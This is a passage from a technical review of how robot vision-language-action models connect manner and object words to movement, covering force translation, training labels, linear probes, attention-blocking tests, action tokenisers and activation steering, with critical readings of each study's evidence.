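Even after this rescaling, the model captured manner less well than direction. The researchers scored its descriptions by their similarity to the person's own words, with 1 as a perfect match. Their best model scored 0.58 for modifiers and 0.78 for whole phrases. The whole-phrase score is the average of the modifier and direction scores, so the direction score must have been about 0.98. When they left a modifier out of training, the best whole-phrase score fell to 0.68.

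There is probably no single correct force for "gently", but some forces are better than others. For a 60-gram egg with a friction coefficient of 0.5, DeliGrasp's formula implies that any grip below about 1.2 newtons will drop the egg, and at some higher force the shell will crack. "Gently" has to mean a force between these limits, but one user may want 2 newtons where another wants 5. A test that counts only 2 newtons as correct would fail a robot that did what the second user wanted. A fairer test would check that the robot grips more softly with the word than without it, stays within the egg's limits, and responds sensibly to "more gently". Spiegel and Konidaris's method suits these differences between users because each user can keep correcting the robot until the result is right.

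### π0.7 and its labels

DeliGrasp and CompliantVLA-adaptor calculate a setting and pass it to a conventional controller. In π0.7, from April 2026, the VLA itself learns what the setting means. Ai and colleagues give an example prompt with the task "peel vegetables", the subtask "pick up the peeler", a speed of 8000, a quality of 5 and "false" for mistakes. The speed is the episode's length in steps, rounded to the nearest 500, so 8000 means 160 seconds at 50 steps a second.

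The speed labels for training come from timing the recordings, and people add the labels for quality and mistakes. Ai and colleagues hide all three labels in 15 per cent of training examples, and sometimes hide one at random, so the model can also work without them. When the robot is in use, they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. They set the speed to the 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task, which means a run faster than about 85 per cent of the recordings.

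The operator can also exaggerate the effect of the labels, much as Fang and colleagues did with an instruction. At each step in refining an action chunk, the model then adds an extra 1.3 to 2.2 times the difference the labels make.

The labels clearly improve performance. Ai and colleagues trained a version without them and compared it with the full model on making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. The full model did better on every task, and the biggest gap was in successes per hour. It also beat a version trained without recordings of earlier robots' own attempts. In another experiment, they sorted laundry recordings by speed and quality and trained eight models, with and without labels, on the best 30 per cent, the best 50, the best 80 and all of the data. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, but extra data could make the models without labels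 worse, presumably because nothing marked which recordings to imitate.

These comparisons show that the labels help the model separate good recordings from bad ones. They are weaker evidence that changing the speed label adjusts how fast the robot moves, because every run used labels for a fast, clean performance. Episode length also depends on mistakes, so a request for 12,000 steps might produce repeated fumbling rather than slow movement. The 500-step bins are also coarse for short actions, so placing an egg in a bowl could get the same label whether it took 6 seconds or 14.

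Training ties "8000" in the speed command to a measured duration, but nothing comparable ties "slowly" to one. The command is text in the prompt, so one could say that the model has learned the meaning of a phrase, but the developers could probably have used arbitrary codes for the speeds and got a similar result. Ai and colleagues report no test that puts "slowly" in the task text and leaves the speed label unchanged. A separate language model could read "slowly" and fill in a larger number. The robot would then respond to the word, but the knowledge of what "slowly" means would be in that language model.

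The tests with ordinary instructions give better evidence about words. In 14 scenarios set in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 and π0.6. It also did better on indirect requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. In the most demanding test, Ai and colleagues asked for rubbish to go in the tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what robots did in the training data. Earlier models struggled, like the policies that infer the task from the scene, but π0.7 could often do it.

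In a second reversal, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed the opposite. π0.7 needed a separate image generator for this, which turns the instruction into a picture of what the cameras should see a few seconds later. The words affected the arm's movement partly through that picture, which can specify places and objects but not force.

π0.7 follows words for what to do and labels for how to do it. The same method could work for force if the developers had recordings that include measured grip force and added a field for it.

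### Training on words and movements without pictures

*LA4VLA*, from June 2026, relies on training to link words to movements, but it trains a model without images so that the model can't guess the action from the scene. A vision-language model first cut 9,560 recordings from a large robot dataset into short actions and described each one, for example as "lower the object downward toward the target". People checked the results and kept 33,116 actions. The model then trained on the descriptions, the robot's joint states and the movements.

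An ordinary VLA moved in the instructed direction 98 per cent of the time with the usual image and 63 per cent with no image. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, it did so 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. After training without images, the new model moved in the right direction 99 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when given the joint state from an opposite movement. But both tests of the new model hid the camera images, so they don't show that it would follow the words against a misleading picture.

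The success rates after further training on each set of tasks are better evidence. MetaWorld in the table is another set of simulated tasks.

| First stage of training | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 38.3% |
| Short actions with images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 48.3% |
| Short actions without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
| Both, mixed | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.3% |

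The physical robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine squares. The starting scene didn't reveal the target, so the robot had to use the instruction. The rise in success rate from 48.3 to 81.7 per cent, over 60 attempts for each policy, is therefore fairly good evidence that the words had gained influence over the robot's actions.

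The descriptions cover the type of action and its direction, such as lifting, pushing or moving left, but not its manner. Adding "slowly" would be easy, because a program can calculate speed from the recorded movement, but "gently" would again need force measurements.

### Inspecting the link, and what it leaves out

The best argument for explicit translation is that engineers can check it without moving a robot. They can give DeliGrasp a thousand object descriptions, list the forces it would use and look for absurd ones. They can also trace a failure to its cause. The larger avocado slipped because the model's estimate was 107 grams too low. DeliGrasp never lifted a 900-gram bag of rice because that needed an estimated 26.5 newtons and the gripper can apply only 16. Better language understanding would not have helped with the rice. In a VLA that goes straight from words to movements, these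 two failures might look identical.

A translator may also cope better with unfamiliar wording than a policy that learns force words from robot data. Tejwani and colleagues matched free text to the nearest phrase in their vocabulary. "I want you to ease ahead over time" produced a gradually increasing forward force, and "I like apples" produced almost no force, though these are only examples. The Tabero policies, which learned their force words from robot data, hardly distinguished "forcefully" from "lightly" when neither word was in their training.

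A translator is limited to the quantities its designers foresaw. Putting an egg in a bowl gently involves the grip, the speed of the descent, the height at which the fingers open, and keeping clear of the rim. DeliGrasp sets only the grip. A robot that combined it with a compliant arm could still drop the egg from 10 cm above the bowl. The designers could add a setting for release height, but they would have to think of it first, and "carefully" would need a much longer list of settings. The settings also interfere with each other. For example, a more compliant arm presses less hard on what it touches but follows its path less accurately.

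Learning from demonstrations doesn't entirely escape this objection. Tactile-VLA and Tabero learned their force words from examples, but only after their developers had added force to the action space. Learning does have the advantage that it can pick up habits nobody listed. A person who handles an egg gently will probably also approach more slowly and let go closer to the bottom of the bowl. A policy trained on many such demonstrations could learn these habits together. It couldn't learn them from Tabero's gentle recordings, which differ from the firm ones only in gripper stiffness. Tactile-VLA's soft demonstrations came from people and might contain such habits, but Tactile-VLA measured only the force.

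## Looking for the word inside the model

Swapping the instruction can show that a robot picks up the ketchup when asked for the milk, but not where in the network the request lost its effect. Researchers therefore search the model's internal activity for information about which object was requested. They nearly always find it, but its presence is weaker evidence than it seems that the request controls the robot's movement.

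### What a probe can find

The usual tool is a linear probe. An experimenter runs the model on many instructions, records the vector *h* at one layer each time, and labels each vector, for example with the object that the instruction named. A simple classifier then learns a set of weights *w<sub>c</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>c</sub>* for every label *c*, and picks the label with the highest score:

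$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c)$$

If the probe usually predicts the label correctly for vectors outside its training set, the label is decodable at that layer. Probing does not change the model.

A probe can score high because of its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and trained new probes to predict these labels. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with random labels, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

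A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2 per cent on the control task, which uses random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so it learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks look little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the ideal probe would simply memorise each word's label. Robot instructions are whole sentences, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that it is also unclear how to build a control task for them.

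The bigger problem for robots is that a model can contain information without using it. As Belinkov points out, the probe is trained separately from the model, and the model's outputs play no part in the probe's score. His review describes an experiment in which a property had the same value throughout a model's training data, so it was useless for the model's task, but a probe could still learn to predict it. In another, researchers deleted grammatical properties from a language model's activity and found that a high probe score did not necessarily mean the deletion would do much harm. But a third group used their probe to adjust a model's activity, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. A probe can therefore find information that the model uses, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model uses it.

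### Four policies and the wrong object

*Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026) applies probes to robots that demonstrably fail to follow the instruction. Jiang and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict camera images as well as actions. The instruction was always "pick up the … and place it in the basket". They kept the scene the same and named a different object that the robot could see and reach.

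| Setting and model | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task | Went for the old object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Physical robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
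| Physical robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Lack of skill doesn't explain the simulated failures well. When π0.5 went for the requested object, it finished the task about nine times in ten, slightly more often than with the old object. Every object in these scenes also appeared in the training data. Learning to predict images didn't help, since the two world-action models went for the requested object less than 2 per cent of the time.

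The policies did respond to language, however. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, built from templates and word lists that could produce something like "A hollow whale has been spotted beside the pizza". The next table shows how often each policy completed the original task with its normal instruction and with a random sentence. RoboTwin 2.0 is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms.

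| Tasks | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 98.8 → 66.4% | 97.7 → 53.2% | 98.2 → 37.4% | 98.5 → 75.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.2 → 64.9% | 98.5 → 52.8% | 100.0 → 87.0% | 99.6 → 49.2% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.0 → 11.7% | 97.5 → 4.0% | 97.0 → 4.8% | 97.2 → 12.0% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4 → 78.6% | 94.4 → 59.6% | 95.2 → 47.6% | 98.5 → 79.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 72.8 → 48.9% | 69.5 → 48.4% | 91.9 → 51.0% | 92.9 → 59.6% |

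The Goal group stands out because its scenes, unlike those in the other groups, don't reveal the task, so a policy without a usable instruction can only guess. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found the same pattern with empty instructions in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, where π0.5 succeeded in 31.6 per cent of attempts on the Object group and 5.8 per cent on Goal.

Replacing only the nouns did less damage. On Goal, π0.5 still succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time when random words replaced the object names. The words that remained help explain this. The instructions kept their verbs and prepositions, and the list of 45 words to be replaced doesn't include "stove", so "Put the bowl on the stove" kept its destination.

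Jiang and colleagues rightly conclude that insensitivity to language can't explain the wrong choices, but much of the policies' sensitivity looks like confusion. In the Object group, all four policies completed the old task less often after a random sentence than after a clear request for a different object. GR00T N1.7 completed it 52.8 per cent of the time after a random sentence and 90.9 per cent after a clear request. If the policies had been acting on what the words meant, they should have completed the old task less often after the clear request.

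### Words that change the planned movement

To see where the words have an effect, Jiang and colleagues used what they call an action lens. At each step in refining an action from noise, the lens takes the unfinished activity after a given layer and sends it straight to the model's own output stage, which turns it into a provisional action. The researchers then compared the provisional action *â<sub>q</sub>* under a changed instruction *q* with the one under the original instruction:

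$$D_q = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \hat{a}_q - \hat{a}_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2$$

Here *d* is the number of values in the action. The images, the robot's state and the starting noise were the same in both cases, so any difference came from the words. Random sentences generally changed the action most, followed by the name of another visible object, then the name of an object that wasn't there. The gaps mostly widened in the later refinement steps.

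The measure gives the size of a change but not its direction. *D* is the same whether "milk" shifts the planned movement 2 cm towards the milk or 2 cm away from it. The curves also come from a single successful run per model, so the ordering could differ on other tasks.

### The requested object is decodable

Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after the models were fine-tuned on the robot tasks. They used ten scenes with six requests each for LIBERO (60 combinations) and six scenes with six requests each for the physical robot (36 combinations). They averaged the models' activity over all the words of the instruction, then trained one probe to identify the requested object and another to identify the scene. Both probes were right nearly every time on combinations held back from training, and fine-tuning made no real difference.

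This shows that the models had not lost all information about the requested object, which is all the researchers conclude from it. Such a loss would have been surprising, because the averaged activity includes the positions of the object's own name, and each layer of such a network adds to the existing vectors rather than replacing them. Every sentence also follows the same template, and each product in the LIBERO set appears in six of the ten scenes, so a probe that had learned to spot the word "milk" in some scenes could spot it in the others.

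Hewitt and Liang's control shows the weakness, even as a thought experiment. If each product were assigned a random number, such as 7 for milk and 2 for ketchup, a probe trained to predict the number should do as well as the probe for the object, because both only have to recognise a word. The selectivity would be about zero. A more demanding test would be to train a probe on the activity at the part of the image that shows the milk carton, and have it predict whether the instruction referred to that carton or to something else. If the probe also worked for objects left out of its training, that would be evidence that the model had connected the word to the object on the table.

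The scene result is more informative than the object result. No word in the instruction identifies the scene, so the scene information at the word positions must have come from the camera images.

Grant and colleagues found a similar mismatch between probes and behaviour. In each model's late layers, their probes identified the kind of instruction the model had received, such as normal, empty or negated, with more than 99 per cent accuracy. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Here too the probe may be detecting the wording, since a model can clearly encode the word "don't" without treating it as a prohibition.

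### How much the words contribute

The next question is how much the action expert takes from the words. It collects information through attention, in which each action position adds up vectors from other positions, giving some more weight than others. Jiang and colleagues added up everything that an action position *i* received from a source position *j* across all layers, called the sum *e<sub>ij</sub>*, and compared its length with those of the other sources:

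$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij} \rVert}{\sum_{j'} \lVert e_{ij'} \rVert}$$

They then added up the shares of all the instruction's words.

| Model | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

Images or the robot's own joint readings supplied larger shares than the words did. The words' share is a poor guide to how much a policy depends on its instruction, although Jiang and colleagues read the smaller share as a weak contribution from language. Random sentences cut π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO Spatial, where the words' share was over 25 per cent, and RoboTwin, where it was 1.7 per cent.

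One reason may be that the words also act through the image. In π0.5, image and instruction positions exchange information before the action expert reads either, so an image position can carry part of the instruction, which the measure would count as vision. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the two routes by blocking attention along one or both. Each cell of the table shows how often π0.5 succeeded in 200 attempts.

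| Blocked route | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| From words to actions | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 39.0% |
| Between words and images | 11.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 46.0% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

The policy needs the instruction for the Goal tasks, yet it did just as well on them when the action expert could not read the words. When the words and images could not mix, it did little better than guessing. The instruction evidently affected the movement through the image positions. With both routes blocked, most of the scores are close to those Fang and colleagues got from π0.5 by deleting the instruction.

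The third row is harder to interpret. Success on the Long tasks fell to zero when only the mixing of words and image was blocked, but recovered to 71.5 per cent when the action expert also lost access to the words. The unmixed words seem to have disrupted the actions, so a drop in that row can't be attributed only to losing the instruction.

The routes also differ between models. OpenVLA failed every task when its actions had no access to the text, though the blocked text also included the fixed wording around the instruction. Shi and colleagues therefore say their results show which routes a model needs under this particular intervention, not how it would fail in ordinary use.

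### From grouping by object to grouping by scene

If the object's name survives fine-tuning, something else about the activity may have changed. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 60 averaged vectors from π0.5 using UMAP, a method that reduces long vectors to points on a two-dimensional map while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. Before fine-tuning, the vectors grouped by requested object, whatever the scene. After fine-tuning, they still grouped by object in the first layer, but in the middle layers they grouped by scene. In the last layer they were more scattered, with some grouping by object.

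Maps of this kind can mislead, so the researchers also split the vectors into 12 patterns that were the same before and after fine-tuning, and measured how strongly each pattern was active in each combination of scene and object. They then calculated how much of the variation only the scene could explain, and how much only the object could:

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{object}}, \qquad U_{\text{object}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{scene}}$$

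Each *R*² is the share of a pattern's variation that the named factors predict. Suppose the object alone predicts 60 per cent of the variation, the scene alone 20 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. Then *U*<sub>object</sub> is 60 per cent and *U*<sub>scene</sub> is 20 per cent. After fine-tuning, all 12 patterns depended more on the scene and less on the object, in every layer analysed from the second onwards.

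The shift makes sense, since the scene was enough to identify the task in the training data. But a feature can account for a large share of the variation without having a large influence on the arm. A small difference between "milk" and "ketchup" could still steer the hand if the action expert responded strongly to it. It would help to compare these policies with one trained on scenes that don't reveal the task, like those in InstructMove. If that policy followed its instructions and its activity still grouped by scene, the grouping would not be the problem.

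Jiang and colleagues say they have not established a causal mechanism. Their one illustration of visual attention doesn't establish one either. When the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it. The misplaced attention could have caused the wrong grasp, or both could have resulted from the same underlying tendency.

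A stronger test would change the model's activity directly. In a scene where the robot always takes the ketchup, an experimenter could strengthen the pattern for "milk", or remove the pattern for the scene, and see whether the hand goes to the milk. An equally large random change should not have the same effect. The experimenter would also have to move the milk, to check that the hand goes to the carton rather than to a remembered location. Grant and colleagues have done part of this. By editing activity at the instruction's positions, they got four of five models to select the right goal with an empty instruction, while random edits of the same size did not. An empty instruction is an easier case, though, than one where the words and the scene disagree.

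### Do the codes for movements keep verbs apart?

Probes of the instruction look for the word as the model takes it in, but a distinction between words can also be lost in the output of models that write their movements as a sequence of codes. If "push" and "slide" end up with the same codes, the robot will move the same way for both, however well the model understands the words. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Reconstruction*, using 27,271 recordings that covered 17 verbs. The recordings came from BridgeV2, a collection in which people steered a real robot arm and described each task in their own words.

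They began by asking how much the movement reveals about the verb. If *Y* is the verb and *X* is what a classifier gets to see, the information in *X* is

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. Guessing the verb with no evidence leaves about 2.72 bits of uncertainty. The arm's movement removed 1.26 bits, the first and last camera images removed 1.48, and both together removed 1.54.

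So the movement gave the classifier some information that the images had not, but only 0.059 bits, or about 2 per cent of the original uncertainty. About two thirds of that came from "move" and "put", which hardly differ in manner. The people who wrote the descriptions may have used the two words for slightly different tasks. "Push" is closer to a manner word, but it contributed only 0.005 bits, partly because it is rare.

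Li and colleagues then converted the movements into codes in three ways. The first was binning, as in OpenVLA. The second, FAST, describes a movement by its frequencies, a bit like a compressed sound file. The third, a VQ-VAE, is a network that learns its own set of codes by trying to reproduce the movement from them. All three made the verb harder to recover, and stronger compression generally made it harder still. This happens because the methods are designed to reproduce the numbers, and a small numerical difference can separate two verbs while a large one may not change the meaning.

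Their remedy, SALT, trains a VQ-VAE with an extra demand:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The first term penalises errors in the reproduced movement, and the second keeps the set of codes stable. For the third, a language model that doesn't change during training receives the codes for a whole recording and has to produce the instruction that went with it. Training adjusts the codes to reduce the language model's errors, and *λ* sets how much those errors count. The researchers then discard the language model and train the robot policy as usual.

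They trained three copies of a small VLA that differed only in their codes, and gave each copy 96 attempts at four simulated tasks. The verb score in the table measures how well a probe recovers the verb, averaged so that rare verbs count as much as common ones. The score is 53.0 for the original movements.

| Codes | Success | Error in reproducing movements | Verb score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 31.2% | 0.113 | 30.3 |
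| VQ-VAE | 42.7% | 0.080 | 37.3 |
| SALT | 71.9% | 0.088 | 39.1 |

Some of SALT's codes became specific to one verb. When one code appeared, the verb was "flip" 98 per cent of the time. Another mostly meant "turn", and it also covered recordings labelled "lever vertical to front", a label that describes the same action without using the verb. The ordinary VQ-VAE put these movements under codes that it also used for many other actions.

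The gain in success is large, but the verbs may not be responsible for it. SALT beat the VQ-VAE by 29 percentage points in success and by less than 2 points in verb score. The four tasks were putting a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, one block on another and an eggplant in a basket, and none required the robot to choose between verbs. The extra training used whole instructions, so it may have helped by organising the codes around objects or places. Li and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown how the better codes improve the policy.

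The verb scores depend on how easily a probe can read the information as well as on how much is there. In one test, a probe identified the right verb 62.4 per cent of the time from the vectors that the trained policy used for SALT's codes, and 58.0 per cent of the time from the original movements, even though codes computed from a movement can't contain more information about the verb than the movement does. Some of the information that the other methods appeared to lose may therefore still be in their codes, in a form that the probe couldn't use.

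Better codes would help with a word like "gently" only if the recordings captured what makes a movement gentle. BridgeV2 records the hand's velocity and whether the gripper is open or closed, so its codes could distinguish a slow approach from a fast one but not a light grip from a tight one. The missing experiment for verbs is to keep the same can in the same place and change only the instruction, so that the robot must push the can when told to push and flip it when told to flip.

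## Changing the model's internal activity to see whether the body follows

A probe reads a model's activity without changing it, so it can't show whether different activity would have moved the arm differently. Activation steering tests this by changing chosen parts of the activity while the model runs and measuring the effect on the arm's movement. If strengthening a pattern labelled "slow" slows the arm, that pattern can affect the movement. But the word "slowly" in an instruction might never activate the pattern, and most steering experiments don't check whether it does.

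### How part of a network gets the label "slow"

The method that Häon and colleagues introduced for VLAs acts on the feed-forward part of each layer. This part processes the vector at each position separately, after attention has mixed information between positions. Its output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here *x* is the incoming vector. The *w<sub>i</sub>*, called value vectors, are the same for every input once training is over. The weights *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), called activations, depend on the input. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors across all its layers.

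A value vector has the same form as the vectors from which the model picks its output tokens. Researchers can therefore pass it straight to the output stage and see which tokens it makes more likely. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), which applies the method to navigation models, writes the selection rule as

$$S(c) = \{\, i : \text{TopK}(W_{\text{out}}\, w_i) \cap T(c) \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

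where *W*<sub>out</sub> is the output stage and *T*(*c*) is a list of words for the concept *c*. A value vector joins the set *S* if at least one of those words is among the *K* tokens that it promotes most.

Häon and colleagues picked their vectors for "slow" by hand, searching for keywords among the ten tokens each vector promoted most. One vector in π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, promoted "slow", "slowest", "calm" and "calmer", but also the French word "soeur" (sister). Another promoted "slow", "slowly" and four movement tokens, so that vector already linked the word to some movements. In a random sample of vectors from every layer, recognisable themes were about as common in π0 as in the vision-language model it came from, so robot training had evidently not erased the vocabulary.

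To steer the model, they override the activations of the chosen vectors with a constant *α*:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S \\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a "slow" vector would normally have an activation of 0.5, and *α* is 10. The layer's output then contains an extra 9.5 times that vector, and the later layers process the changed output. The method changes nothing else in the model and needs no further training.

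### "Fast" and "slow" in simulation

Häon and colleagues first steered OpenVLA on the ten long tasks in LIBERO. They tried clusters of 10 and 20 vectors and six values of *α* from 2 to 20, with ten runs per task for each setting. Movements under the "fast" clusters were on average 27.73 per cent larger than under the "slow" clusters, and up to 148.54 per cent larger in some settings.

The effects varied widely around the average. Effect sizes (the difference between two means divided by the spread of the measurements) ranged from −0.091, where the "slow" cluster moved the arm slightly more than the "fast" one, to 1.419, which is very large. The paper reports all ten of its matched comparisons as statistically significant, but an effect as small as −0.091 would normally need more than a thousand pairs of measurements to reach the stated significance level, and each setting had only 100 runs.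 The pairs were probably single steps. Steps within a run depend heavily on each other, so the test would overstate how certain the result is.

The 27.73 per cent is also the gap between "fast" and "slow", not between either one and the unsteered robot, so it could appear if both clusters worked or if one slowed the arm and the other did nothing.

In a related test, vectors for "up" moved the hand much more when they came from the later half of the layers than from the earlier half. This is consistent with the model computing the details of a movement in its later layers, although movement tokens appeared among the top tokens in every layer.

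### On a physical arm

The next tests used π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. In one task the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, and the researchers measured how high it lifted the toy. In the other it put a toy seal on a plate, and they measured the size of each step. They strengthened six vectors at a time, with ten runs per condition.

The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest steps. "High" and "fast" had hardly any effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movement as high and fast. The random vectors also had little effect, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance would slow the arm. The weak results for "high" and "fast" support this, since those interventions were as strong as the ones for "low" and "slow". However, the random control used the same six vectors throughout, and another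 set might have had a different effect.

The speed test has a bigger limitation. At every step the model calculated an action for each condition, but the robot executed only the unsteered one. This made the comparison fair, because the model received the same camera images in every condition. But it also meant the arm never moved slowly. The test shows only that steering made the next planned step smaller from positions the unsteered arm had reached. A steered arm would soon reach different positions, where it might speed up again, stop or drop the seal. In the height test the robot did execute the steered actions, so the result for "low" is better evidence that the body follows than the result for "slow". The paper gives no success rates for either test.

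The robot's training data also limit what this result shows. Häon and colleagues recorded the penguin task 75 times, with equal numbers of low, medium and high lifts, and the seal task 120 times at three speeds. They left the heights and speeds out of the instructions to test whether the model would connect them to words it had learned elsewhere. It apparently did for "low" and "slow". But the model had already trained on slow movements, and steering may only have selected them. The result doesn't show that steering could produce a slow movement in a model trained at only one speed.

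Adding the words to the prompt, which then read "slow safe place seal on blue plate", changed the movement less than steering did. The comparison puts prompting at a slight disadvantage, because the model had been fine-tuned on only two sentences for this task, and neither contained a word about speed.

"Safe" is in that prompt because the researchers used it as a second keyword. Three of the six "slow" vectors promote "safe" and "safety" rather than "slow", so the test mixed two concepts. The researchers also mention "careful" as a concept that could have its own cluster, but didn't test one. In discussing limitations, they warn that a cluster might combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Both would make the steps smaller, so measuring step size couldn't distinguish them.

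### Adjusting the push as the robot moves

A constant *α* pushes equally hard whether the hand is crossing open space or putting a mug in a microwave. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, show a robot that lifts the mug too high under constant steering and hits the top of the microwave. They instead adjust *α* at each step *t* according to the error *e*, the difference between a target speed or height and the current one:

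$$\alpha_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{k=0}^{t} e_k + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

This is a PID controller, which pushes harder when the error is large, has lasted a long time or is growing. A second version uses reinforcement learning to choose how strongly to activate each vector, and part of the reward is for finishing the task.

The table gives the results for speed in OpenVLA, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The PID controller's target was 30 centimetres per second.

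| Steering | Average speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Constant, *α* = 5 | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Constant, *α* = 10 | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Constant, *α* = 20 | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 14.2 | 76.1% |

Babu and colleagues present this as a better balance between steering and success. The success rates are much better than under strong constant steering, but the robot moved no faster than it did without steering, and measures that count only the fastest parts of each run barely changed. The average height was also the same, 0.79 metres, without steering and with either controller. The strongest constant steering, which was supposed to raise the hand, lowered it to 0.76 metres and cut success to 27.4 per cent.

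The method did better on pick-and-place tasks in SimplerEnv. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second, and the success rate rose from 40 to 48.9 per cent. The higher success rate may have little to do with speed, since the controller earned rewards for finishing tasks.

None of this tests the model's concept of "fast", because the ten vectors came from the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". Babu and colleagues argue that speed unfolds over time, so a model that sees only the present moment can't represent it the way it represents height. That seems too strong for OpenVLA, where each action is a shift of the hand and the size of the shift sets the speed. The collapse at *α* = 20 is more useful for interpreting other steering experiments, because it shows that an intervention can change the movement and also ruin the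 behaviour. A change in speed is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

### Learning a direction from movements

Value vectors get their labels from words. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, get theirs from what the robot does. They record the model's average activity *x* at one layer during ordinary runs, and fit a linear probe that predicts some feature of the behaviour, such as how high the arm will lift an object:

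$$\hat{\xi} = W^{\top} x + b$$

If the prediction is above the allowed maximum, they add the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\, \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the limit is 10 cm and the probe predicts a lift of 14 cm. The change *u* shifts the activity just far enough for the probe to predict 10 cm. If the probe predicts 8 cm, *u* is zero. This method guarantees that the probe's prediction stays within the limit, but not that the arm's actual height does, so the researchers had to measure the height separately.

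They tested the method on π0.5 and compared it with rewording the instruction and with Häon and colleagues' value vectors. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted in 100 simulated runs with the bottle and 50 physical runs for each of the other tasks.

| Wanted behaviour | No intervention | Changed wording | Value vectors | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
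| Hold a full mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The mug task is the closest of these to a test of a manner word, because the robot picks up the same object in every run and only how it holds the mug changes. All the methods picked up the mug successfully, so the learned direction's higher figure doesn't come from a few successful grasps among many failures.

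These experiments are some of the clearest demonstrations that internal activity can control a robot's behaviour, but they give little evidence about the role of words. The researchers fitted the direction for "handle" to runs in which the robot happened to take the handle, so it may correspond to the concept of a handle, to a place on the table, or to the start of a particular reach. The same is true of the direction for "banana". A direction that leads the robot away from the fork may have nothing to do with blenders or safety.

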